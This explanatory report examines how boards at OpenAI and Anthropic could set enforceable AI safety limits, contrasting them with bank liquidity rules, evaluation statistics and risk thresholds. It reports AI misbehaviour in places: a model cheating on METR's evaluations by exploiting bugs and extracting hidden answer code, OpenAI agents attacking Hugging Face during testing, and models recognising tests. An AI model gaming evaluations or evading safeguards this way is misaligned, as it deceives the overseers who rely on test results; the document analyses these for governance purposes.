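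Christiano is an unusually outspoken choice for OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that the world should judge developers by results it can verify.

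The Delaware Department of Justice required OpenAI to have at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, who did not serve on the PBC's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026, one year after the restructuring, to comply. With Christiano's appointment, he and Kolter satisfy the requirement.

California's wording is less clear. It required that "at least one current NFP director" (the NFP is the nonprofit), in addition to the SSC's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano counts if "current" means in office at the deadline. If it means in office when OpenAI signed the memorandum in October 2025, he does not count, and one of the directors serving at that time had to leave the PBC's board.

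The second reading better fits the apparent purpose of giving the nonprofit more directors who have no role in running the business. Even OpenAI's critics did not insist on the first reading. Shortly before Christiano's appointment, *Not For Private Gain* urged OpenAI to name a second nonprofit-only director but did not ask that it be an existing director. OpenAI probably met the deadline in California too, but the wording leaves room for argument.

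The appointment did not give the committee a majority from outside the PBC's board. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman all still serve on the committee, three of its five members are also PBC directors. The memorandum gives no outside body a role in choosing the members of the Foundation's board or the committee. A Foundation board made up mostly of PBC directors could therefore normally replace the committee's members, as long as it followed the rule about the chair.

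### Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic's outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), chooses a majority of the company's directors but does not approve or reject the company's decisions. The trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which Anthropic created in its charter. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic tied the increases to time and the amount of money it raised.

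Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined Anthropic's board in April 2026, giving the trust's appointees a majority, according to an Anthropic announcement that Kingston quoted in an online discussion. Stokel-Walker reported that when Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, the trust could appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors.

The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic expects them to balance the public's interests with those of its stockholders. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the trust. In October 2026 the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined trustees including Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

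The blogger known as thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's October prospectus, concluded that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds partly support this view. However, the trust's main job is to choose directors, and that requires sound judgment of people at least as much as knowledge of models. (Christiano was himself a trustee in 2023, so both companies have turned to the same expert.)

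If executives plan a model release that the trustees of Anthropic's trust consider reckless, the trustees can advise against it, since Anthropic describes the trust's role as selecting directors and advising the board and company leaders. They cannot order the executives to stop, and they cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained. An Anthropic spokesperson said the same in TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

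If the executives ignored the advice, the trustees could ask the four directors they had chosen to intervene, and replace any who refused. If all four agreed, they could outvote the other three and stop the release or replace Amodei. This might take weeks, and a company can release a model in a day, so the trustees' power would work better for setting limits in advance. They could choose directors who were willing to adopt safety limits and could do so long before a particular release was in dispute.

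The trust's directors also work under a weaker rule than OpenAI's. Anthropic is a PBC too, and its board must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its public purpose. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that this purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. The directors can therefore put safety ahead of profit, but they may also consider the financial cost of doing so.

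### The founders' share of the votes

Anthropic's seven co-founders control most of the votes that the trust does not. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that they hold a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. That share has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, and the public's shares have the other 49.9%. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders who agree can therefore decide the election of the other three directors. The founders include Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, who also chairs the board.

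This protects the company from investors who might want it to take more risks, but it does little to protect the public from the founders, who include the executives a safety limit is supposed to bind.

**Overruling the trust.** In June 2026, before the listing, Fortune reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. According to thezvi, the structure in the October prospectus lets the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The employees vote through Class E shares, which carry no right to profits. The company distributes these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock that employees have pledged to charity. The shares carry votes only on special matters and expire when the founders' share does.

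The founders and employees may protect the mission better than outside investors would. Many of them joined because they worry about AI. Any trust also needs some remedy for trustees who act badly. But the people who can overrule the trust all work, or have worked, for the company it is supposed to check. If the trustees forced a long halt in development that most founders and employees opposed, the trustees might be overruled. Stokel-Walker reported that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties, so a single executive could not make one alone.

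Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once most of them have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover. If someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of the trust's shares, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

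Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Unlike the trust, the committee consists of directors, so the board could authorize the committee to make decisions about models.

It is unclear whether the board has done so. Stokel-Walker could not readily tell from the prospectus who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told him he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board. The full board could still intervene, but only if it heard about the release in time.

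The trust's control is meant to make directors more independent of executives, but it also exempts Anthropic from some of Nasdaq's usual rules on independence. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because a single body elects most of its board. KSL noted that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. Without the exemption, that committee would have to be independent.

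### The White House accord and the other developers

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

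A board committee's value depends on the same four choices, which its name alone does not settle. OpenAI and Anthropic already had committees that could fill the role. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are not known to have designated one, so it is unclear whether any group of directors at those companies has a specific mandate to stop a dangerous model.

| | OpenAI: SSC | Anthropic: LTBT | Anthropic: safety and risk committee | Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI |
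|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the power** | Board resolution, contract with the PBC, agreements with two states | Class T shares created in the charter | Authority delegated by the board; extent unclear | No committee designation found |
| **Whose interests count** | Only the mission, on safety and security | The public's, balanced with stockholders' | Stockholders', affected people's and the public purpose | Not established |
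| **Power over a model** | Can require safeguards and halt a release; power over training unclear | Can advise, and can replace a majority of directors | Unclear | Not established |
| **Who can remove or overrule the holders** | Normally the Foundation's board, most of whose members also direct the PBC | Founders and employees acting together | The trust can remove the directors it elects; founders control the election of the rest | Not established |

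According to a paper that Fortune reported on in June, Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's, though Anthropic has not resolved the tension between mission and profit. Anthropic's clear advantage is that its trustees have no seat in the business and no financial interest in it, while most of the directors behind OpenAI's committee also run the company. OpenAI's structure looks stronger on paper for the narrower task of stopping a dangerous release, because its committee can act without first replacing anybody, and directors may not use lost profits as a reason to refuse.

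A designer could combine the two by giving a committee of outsiders explicit authority over both training and release, writing that authority into the charter, and having a body with no financial stake in the lab choose the members. This would still depend on executives complying. OpenAI's board had undisputed authority to dismiss Sam Altman as CEO in November 2023, but he was back within days.

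## Why a safety limit is harder to state than a financial one

A board's authority is of little use if the board cannot tell whether executives have crossed a limit. A bank's directors can usually tell when its reserves have fallen too low, because regulators have specified in detail how to measure them. Frontier developers have no comparable way to measure danger.

### How a bank's liquidity limit works

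Banks lend out most of the money that customers deposit, so even a profitable bank can fail if too many customers withdraw at once. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, developed the liquidity coverage ratio to reduce that danger. A bank must hold enough cash, or assets it can quickly turn into cash, to survive 30 days of severe stress:

**Liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress**

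The Basel Committee's *LCR20 Calculation* (2019) requires the ratio to stay at or above 100% in normal times. A bank estimates outflows by multiplying each type of liability by a run-off rate, the share expected to leave within the 30 days. It then subtracts the cash it expects to receive, as the Committee's *LCR40 Cash inflows and outflows* (2019) explains.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in household deposits with a run-off rate of 5%, and $20 billion in company deposits with a rate of 40%. It would expect to lose $5 billion of the household deposits and $8 billion of the company deposits. If it also expected to receive $3 billion, its net outflows would be $10 billion. With $12 billion in liquid assets, its ratio of liquid assets to net outflows would be 120%. If it then put $3 billion of those assets into long-term loans, the ratio would drop to 90%, and everyone involved would know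 that the bank was $1 billion short.

The limit is enforceable partly because both halves of the ratio are in money, so the bank can compare deposits, bonds and loan repayments directly. Accounting rules determine what the bank owns and owes, and the committee's standard determines how to weight each item. Two competent accountants working from the same books should therefore get nearly the same answer. Banks report the ratio to supervisors at least monthly, and weekly or daily under stress if the supervisors ask. Outside auditors examine the accounts that many of the balances come from.

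A bank also has time to correct a shortfall. It must notify its supervisors immediately if the ratio falls below 100% or if it expects this to happen. It then explains the cause, what it is doing to fix the shortfall and how long the shortfall may last. The bank in the example would still have $9 billion to pay depositors. Banks may run below 100% during a crisis, since the reserve exists for that purpose.

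The run-off rates may be wrong. If frightened households withdrew 15% of their deposits instead of 5%, this bank could run out of money despite having kept to the limit. A limit can be enforced even if the forecast behind it is inaccurate, but executives, directors and supervisors must all use the same method, and executives must not be able to change it on their own.

### Measuring harm without a common unit

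*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that the capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks are a proxy for risk and do not state how likely or severe the harm would be. A director therefore cannot easily compare a cyber threshold with a biological one, or tell whether the company is accepting more danger in one area than the other. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (significant extra help to an attacker) identify a real concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

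Adding a number does not necessarily make a safety limit clearer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an AI system is acceptable because its estimated score of 0.18 is below the organisation's risk threshold of 0.25. Neither figure has a unit, so a director who approved the threshold would not know how much harm it allowed.

A probability is clearer only if the board says what it is the probability of. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the chance of harm in one interaction may be tiny while the chance of some harm during a year is high. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives expected failures as the number of queries multiplied by the failure rate. If a model gives harmful help in one conversation in a million and has 10 million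 conversations a day, the company should expect ten failures a day. The model would meet a limit of one failure per million conversations but would probably exceed a limit of ten failures a year by the second day.

A limit per conversation also lets total harm grow with the business. If the number of users doubled, the expected number of failures would also double, and executives would still be in compliance. An annual limit on total failures prevents this, but executives must then predict how many people will use a model before they can tell whether they may release it.

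### How scoring can decide the result

Evaluators of AI models have few rules like those banks use to account for doubtful items, such as a loan that a borrower may not repay. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. By cheating, it meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

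| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a board had forbidden the chief executive to give staff any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Giving them GPT-5.6 Sol would have been allowed under METR's standard method but would have broken the rule under either of the other methods, even though the model and its answers were the same.

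The board could choose a scoring rule in advance, but the right rule depends on which danger it is concerned about. Cheating should probably count as a failure if the danger is that a model could automate AI research, because the model did not do the work. But if the board is concerned that a model could break out of a restricted environment, some of the cheating is evidence of that ability. Counting cheating as a failure may also understate the model's skill, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly.

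Even with a scoring rule, the estimate would be statistically uncertain. The interval for METR's standard method runs up to 40 hours, so a limit slightly below that would have fallen inside it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that an assessor can use the upper end of an estimate to be cautious, or the lower end to avoid unnecessary restrictions. A board that states only "40 hours" leaves that choice to the executive it is trying to limit.

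METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust, but it still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That judgment may have been sound, but another expert could have weighed the same evidence differently, whereas two accountants calculating a liquidity ratio would normally get the same result.

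The arrangement also fell short of an outside audit. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR said it changed none of its conclusions in response, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

### Why a clean test record proves little

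Even a limit on a failure rate, which seems easier to measure than a time horizon, is hard to verify. Suppose a board forbade executives to release any model that gives harmful help in more than one conversation in 100,000. Testers could hold many conversations with the model and find no failures, yet still not know that the rate was below the limit.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see none, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it to medical researchers who find no cases of a suspected side effect in a trial of more than 30 people.

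To show that a model meets a board's limit of one failure in 100,000 trials, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports tests of 2,000 trials per model. These typically produced no failures, which shows only that the failure rate is probably below one in 667, a bound 150 times the board's limit.

A single failure in 300,000 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 in 100,000. The testers could then no longer say with 95% confidence that the model met the limit, even though the observed rate would be only a third of it. To say so, they would need about 474,000 trials with no more than that one failure.

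For short conversations, this is expensive but possible. For tasks that take a model an hour each, 300,000 trials would occupy 1,000 machines for more than 12 days, and somebody would have to grade the results. An automated grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000 would raise about 300 false alarms for people to check. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) formalises the problem. For any fixed budget, there is a failure rate below which a clean set of independent trials provides no informative evidence of safety. That rate also depends on how failure is defined. A stricter grader that counts borderline answers will find more failures, which makes the rate easier to measure, but the limit then includes events that are less serious.

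The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* generated 9,000 answers from each model by repeating 90 prompts. This is a sensible way to measure how consistently a model handles those prompts, but it reveals much less about other prompts. Failures in real use also come in clusters. Once somebody finds wording that gets around a model's safeguards, other people can copy it, and the next thousand attempts may succeed for the same reason.

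**Representative trials.** *SCARCE* (2026) proposes a way to measure rare failures by estimating how often a model will violate a safety policy when a given fraction of its users are adversarial. That fraction can affect the failure rate more than the model does. If one user in 1,000 is trying to cause harm and succeeds in one conversation in 100, those users alone produce one failure per 100,000 conversations, assuming they use the model as often as everyone else. If their share doubles, the company breaks the board's limit without changing the model. Testers can guess the share before release, but it may rise afterward because the new model is more useful to attackers.

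Researchers are looking for ways to measure rare failures with fewer trials. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* proposes altering a model so that a failure becomes common, measuring the failure rate in the altered model, and working back to the original rate. *SCARCE* breaks a rare failure into a sequence of less rare steps leading to it, and can give an upper bound on the failure rate even if testers stop before the last step. These methods could make strict limits much easier to check, but a board would have to trust their assumptions about how the common failures relate to the rare ones instead of relying on a direct count.

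### Outgrown tests and irreversible harm

Dollars remain a usable measure of a bank's reserves however large the bank becomes, but many AI tests have a limited range. METR's estimate of over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol was far beyond the range in which it considers its tasks reliable. If testers switch to a harder test, they may no longer be able to compare a new model with the old limit. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so a good result may not predict its behaviour in use.

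The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed the attack in none of ten attempts, while the company's Mythos Preview completed it in six. If a later model succeeds in all ten, the test will no longer show how much more dangerous that model's successors are.

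The jump from zero to six also shows how little warning a developer may get. When a bank's ratio falls from 120% to 110%, its managers can act before it reaches 100%, and at 100% the bank still has money. Monthly reporting works because reserves usually change gradually and the bank can replace them. A developer may discover only when it tests a finished model that it has crossed a capability threshold. The model may already have had the ability the board wanted to guard against during the months of training.

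Some harms cannot be reversed, including deaths and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and strip out the safeguards, and the company cannot recall those copies when it later finds a danger. A safety limit therefore has to take effect well before the harm, just as the liquidity limit takes effect before a bank runs out of cash. OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 was an early step of this kind. But no developer knows how far a given test score is from a catastrophe, so none can state its safety margin the way a bank states its margin in dollars.

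### JPMorgan's model and nuclear safety goals

The contrast with finance can be overstated, because executives can get around financial limits too. Banks limit trading losses using value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in twenty. In January 2012, the chief investment office of JPMorgan Chase, an American bank, exceeded its VaR limit four days in a row. On 30 January, it responded by adopting a new VaR model that immediately appeared to halve its risk, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*.

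The bank soon found that it had implemented the new model incorrectly and returned to the old one. Jamie Dimon, its chief executive, told a US Senate panel that adopting the new model "did effectively increase the amount of risk this unit was able to take" (Treasury & Risk, *Dimon grilled on risk model*, 2012). By then the bank had put the office's trading loss at $2 billion.

JPMorgan measured its risk in dollars, did so frequently and had outside auditors. The limit still failed because the office that had exceeded it could change how it calculated the risk. The liquidity ratio offers less room for this, since the Basel standard specifies the calculation. Many safety limits are closer to JPMorgan's VaR limit, because the developer often designs the tests and scores the answers, and Policy Governance lets the chief executive change the measure. A board that set a 40-hour limit on time horizons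 should treat a new way of scoring a model's cheating as a change to the limit.

Regulators in other industries have set numerical goals for rare disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying from cancer that people nearby face from all other causes. The goal was not a regulation, so exceeding it was not in itself a violation, but it influenced the guidelines the commission uses to decide when older plants need safety improvements.

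US aviation has a stricter limit. The probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) noted in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate this, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts and their backups. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours and the aircraft needs only one of them, all three should fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

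A developer could try the same calculation with its safeguards, multiplying the failure rate of each one. An attacker might have to pass an identity check, get the model to comply and avoid a monitor that screens the model's answers. But these failure rates are much less certain than those for aircraft parts. The failures are also unlikely to be independent, because an attacker will look for a method that defeats all the safeguards together. Multiplying the rates could therefore make the system look far safer than it is.

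### Numerical risk thresholds for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that AI developers and regulators start using risk thresholds anyway. They define a risk threshold by how likely and severe a harm would be. A board might, for example, forbid any release with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing 1,000 deaths within a year. Executives could compare each release's risk directly with that limit. They could also use the limit beforehand to set the company's capability thresholds, by working out which capabilities would create too much risk without stronger safeguards.

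Such a threshold would let a company hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard and divide its safety spending consistently. It would also prevent executives from seeing a risk estimate first and then deciding that the risk was acceptable. It would still leave them free to choose the safeguards, much as an Executive Limitation does.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Developers have few past disasters from which to calculate rates, and they don't understand well why models fail. They know how people use their models, but governments hold the intelligence about potential attackers. This uncertainty also lets executives produce whatever estimate would permit a release. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or separate assessors for each stage of an attack, so that no one person controls the total. That would make manipulation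 harder, but the estimates would still be unreliable if all the assessors lacked good data.

The choice of baseline creates another loophole. For a danger that existed before AI, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues generally favour counting only the additional risk that a model creates. But if rivals have already released similar models, a developer could argue that its own adds almost no risk. If every developer argued this way, each might find its own release acceptable while the total danger grew.

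Some people also object that a board would have to put a value on human lives, or decide how much to worry about future generations. Koessler and colleagues reply, convincingly, that companies already make such judgments implicitly whenever they release a model. Directors may want to avoid the criticism that a stated number would attract, but that doesn't justify leaving the judgment unstated.

Anterola and colleagues have since tested how far the available evidence can support a numerical threshold. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the average harm, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

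The researchers calculated that public access to the most advanced models would add about $68 billion in harm a year if defenders gained nothing from AI, and about $31 billion if AI helped defenders prevent 75% of the added harm from common attacks such as phishing. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce attackers' exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The researchers chose the figures for how much each form of restricted access would help without measurements to support them.

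They therefore make a strong claim only about public access, where the annual harm exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of their starting estimate. The comparison is rough because the $1 billion threshold comes from a California law about single incidents, whereas their figure is an annual total made up mostly of small crimes. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

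Partly for these reasons, Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that does not depend on their dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen safeguards for any model that completed the simulated 32-step attack even once within a fixed computing budget. They consider the rule verifiable but not yet enforceable across companies, because no oversight body can compel the necessary audits. But a single company's board could adopt the rule for its own executives and order the audits itself.

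Two other proposals divide a system's total risk into parts. *CENTRY* (2026) sets a "risk budget" that limits how much risk each component may contribute, with ratings for data, hardware and models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams that link the probabilities of related events and are updated as evidence arrives. Either approach could help directors find the assumption an estimate depends on. But *Toward Risk Thresholds* acknowledges that experts have no widely accepted criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable, and better modelling cannot settle that question.

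Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform major decisions but not determine them until estimates improve. They suggest, among other things, that executives notify the board when a threshold is crossed, and that the board might then have a veto. For now, this is probably the best use a board can make of a numerical risk estimate. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten is a poor basis for finding that a chief executive broke a limit, but it gives the board good reason to demand an explanation before a release. Limits that executives can clearly keep or break will mostly concern conditions staff can check directly, such as whether a model in training can reach the internet.

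## Writing a safety limit that executives can follow

A ban on internet access for models in training is fairly easy to check, but an executive could have followed it fully and still been in charge during the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which happened while staff were testing models, not training them. The wording of a limit determines which cases it covers, and most of the hard choices are in details that a one-line ban leaves out.

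### The parts of a limit

A usable limit has seven parts. The table applies them to a rule against releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden condition | What must not happen or exist | A novice gets significant help from the model as customers would receive it, with its safeguards on |
| Activities covered | Training, internal use, release, or several of these | Release only, so theft of the model during training needs another rule |
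| Trigger | What brings the rule into force | The model passes a screening test on laboratory questions |
| Evidence required | What executives must show | Trials in which novices attempt harmless versions of the work, with and without the model |
| Safety margin | How far short of the danger to stop | Testers also try the model with its refusals removed |
| Default | What happens if evidence is late, faulty or unclear | No release |
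| Judge | Who decides whether the evidence is good enough | An outside biologist for the trials, the board for compliance |

Under Policy Governance, the chief executive could settle most of these by reasonable interpretation. That is sensible for the trigger and the choice of tests, because staff know the models better than directors do. The board itself should set the margin and the default and name the judge. These matter mainly in doubtful cases, as most that reach a board will be. An executive who can decide all three can approve a release whenever the tests are unclear.

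### Current thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 was still the latest edition when Not For Private Gain reviewed it in September 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Both companies set thresholds mainly by what a model can do.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps a novice make a known weapon. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | First threshold: significantly helps people with basic technical training make a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Second: replaces the scarce experts needed for a new one |
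| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does so with unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No separate threshold |
| AI research | High: is worth a skilled mid-career engineer to every researcher. Critical: is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
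| Sabotage by the AI itself | No separate threshold; a subject of research | Has enough access and ability that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |

Anthropic's second test for AI research requires progress to be twice as fast as the company's fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the change. The test is stricter than it sounds, because researchers who became twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, a model's "effective" scale grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

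The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, similarly sets "critical capability levels" for dangers including biological and cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. Google tests for signs that a model is approaching one of these levels.

A capability threshold becomes a limit only when the developer attaches a consequence to it. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model rated High, and security controls while it develops one. If the model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" adequate safeguards and security controls. Read literally, the halt ends when OpenAI writes the standard down, even if it hasn't built the safeguards.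 Another clause narrows this gap by requiring that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

The framework does not define "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 edition, objected that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance and so weren't much of a commitment. The framework lists examples of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but OpenAI says the list is not definitive.

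OpenAI's testing rules contain a better safety margin. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. They treat the result as a lower bound on what others might get the model to do. The rules don't give a number for how far below a threshold a model must be, but they favor caution when a result is in doubt.

Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated AI research, for instance, it recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use. Its own, less demanding plan is to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders. Anthropic says of its recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally",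 because the world could end up less safe if it paused while less careful rivals continued.

### Whether the frameworks bind the chief executive

OpenAI's management runs the *Preparedness Framework* and can change it. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or his designee decides. In 2024 OpenAI announced that the Safety and Security Committee would approve the framework, but the framework's update procedure does not mention the committee.

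Sam Altman, the chief executive, appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decision on releases, and can decide without consulting the group. The board "may reverse a decision", but only if directors hear about it. The framework's thresholds therefore guide Altman's judgment without limiting his authority. The board could limit it by, for example, forbidding him to deploy a High model without the required safeguards or to amend the framework without the committee's consent.

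In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document with more legal force, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. The company described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI faces penalties under California law if it violates the new document, which omits the commitment to stop development at the Critical level. A board therefore could not rely on the threat of legal penalties to enforce the most important promise.

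Anthropic's board has more control over the text of its safety policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the policy, the same two people make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The officer also makes judgment calls about what the policy means.

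Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* binds the chief executive to several procedures. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, give its reasons for accepting the risks, and send the full report to the board and the trust. Most of the wording on protections is softer. Anthropic "expects" to meet its recommended standards for several dangers but says it cannot guarantee this. The 2025 edition came closer to an Executive Limitation. It summarised the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks acceptable.

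The current version does contain one strong approval right. If executives justify going ahead largely because rivals' models pose the same dangers anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. This gives the trust a formal say over some decisions, which its power to choose directors does not. It is a good place for a check because the argument is tempting for any company in a race. But the clause applies only if the comparison with rivals plays "a major role", and it does not specify who decides this. An executive could avoid the vote by basing the case on something else.

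A neighbouring clause is better drafted. Anthropic must get an outside review when a report on a highly capable model has redactions that would stop a reader from judging its conclusions. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that the redactions are that serious, so executives cannot avoid the review by disagreeing with the trustees.

When a Google DeepMind model reaches a critical capability level, internal governance bodies review a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before an external launch. In 2025, Google extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In these reviews one group of managers checks another, so they do not amount to a limit that the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, have imposed on its executives.

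### Limiting capabilities, safeguards or outcomes

A board can limit a model's capabilities, require certain protections, or name the harm it will not tolerate, and each kind of limit fails in a different way.

A limit based on capability takes effect before anyone is hurt, and it applies however the harm might come about. But it misses dangers that don't depend on a model crossing the chosen threshold. OpenAI first classed a model as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, weeks after the breach at Hugging Face, so a limit triggered by that classification would have come too late to prevent the breach.

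Capability limits also fail to cover abilities that nobody can measure. OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria, including that it can build tests for the ability. The ability to undermine safeguards, which seems close to what its agents did in July, did not qualify. OpenAI left it among its "research categories", along with a model's ability to hide its skills from testers.

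Requiring a safeguard gives staff something definite to check, such as whether a monitor runs during a test. But a company can have a safeguard and fail to use it when it is needed. OpenAI had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and it later acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". This would not have breached a rule that only required the company to have such monitors. A fixed requirement can also become weaker over time. Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first generation of classifiers, a minimum that is sensible for one model but perhaps low for a much stronger successor.

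A rule that names a particular filter also dictates the method, which is what Carver wanted boards to avoid.

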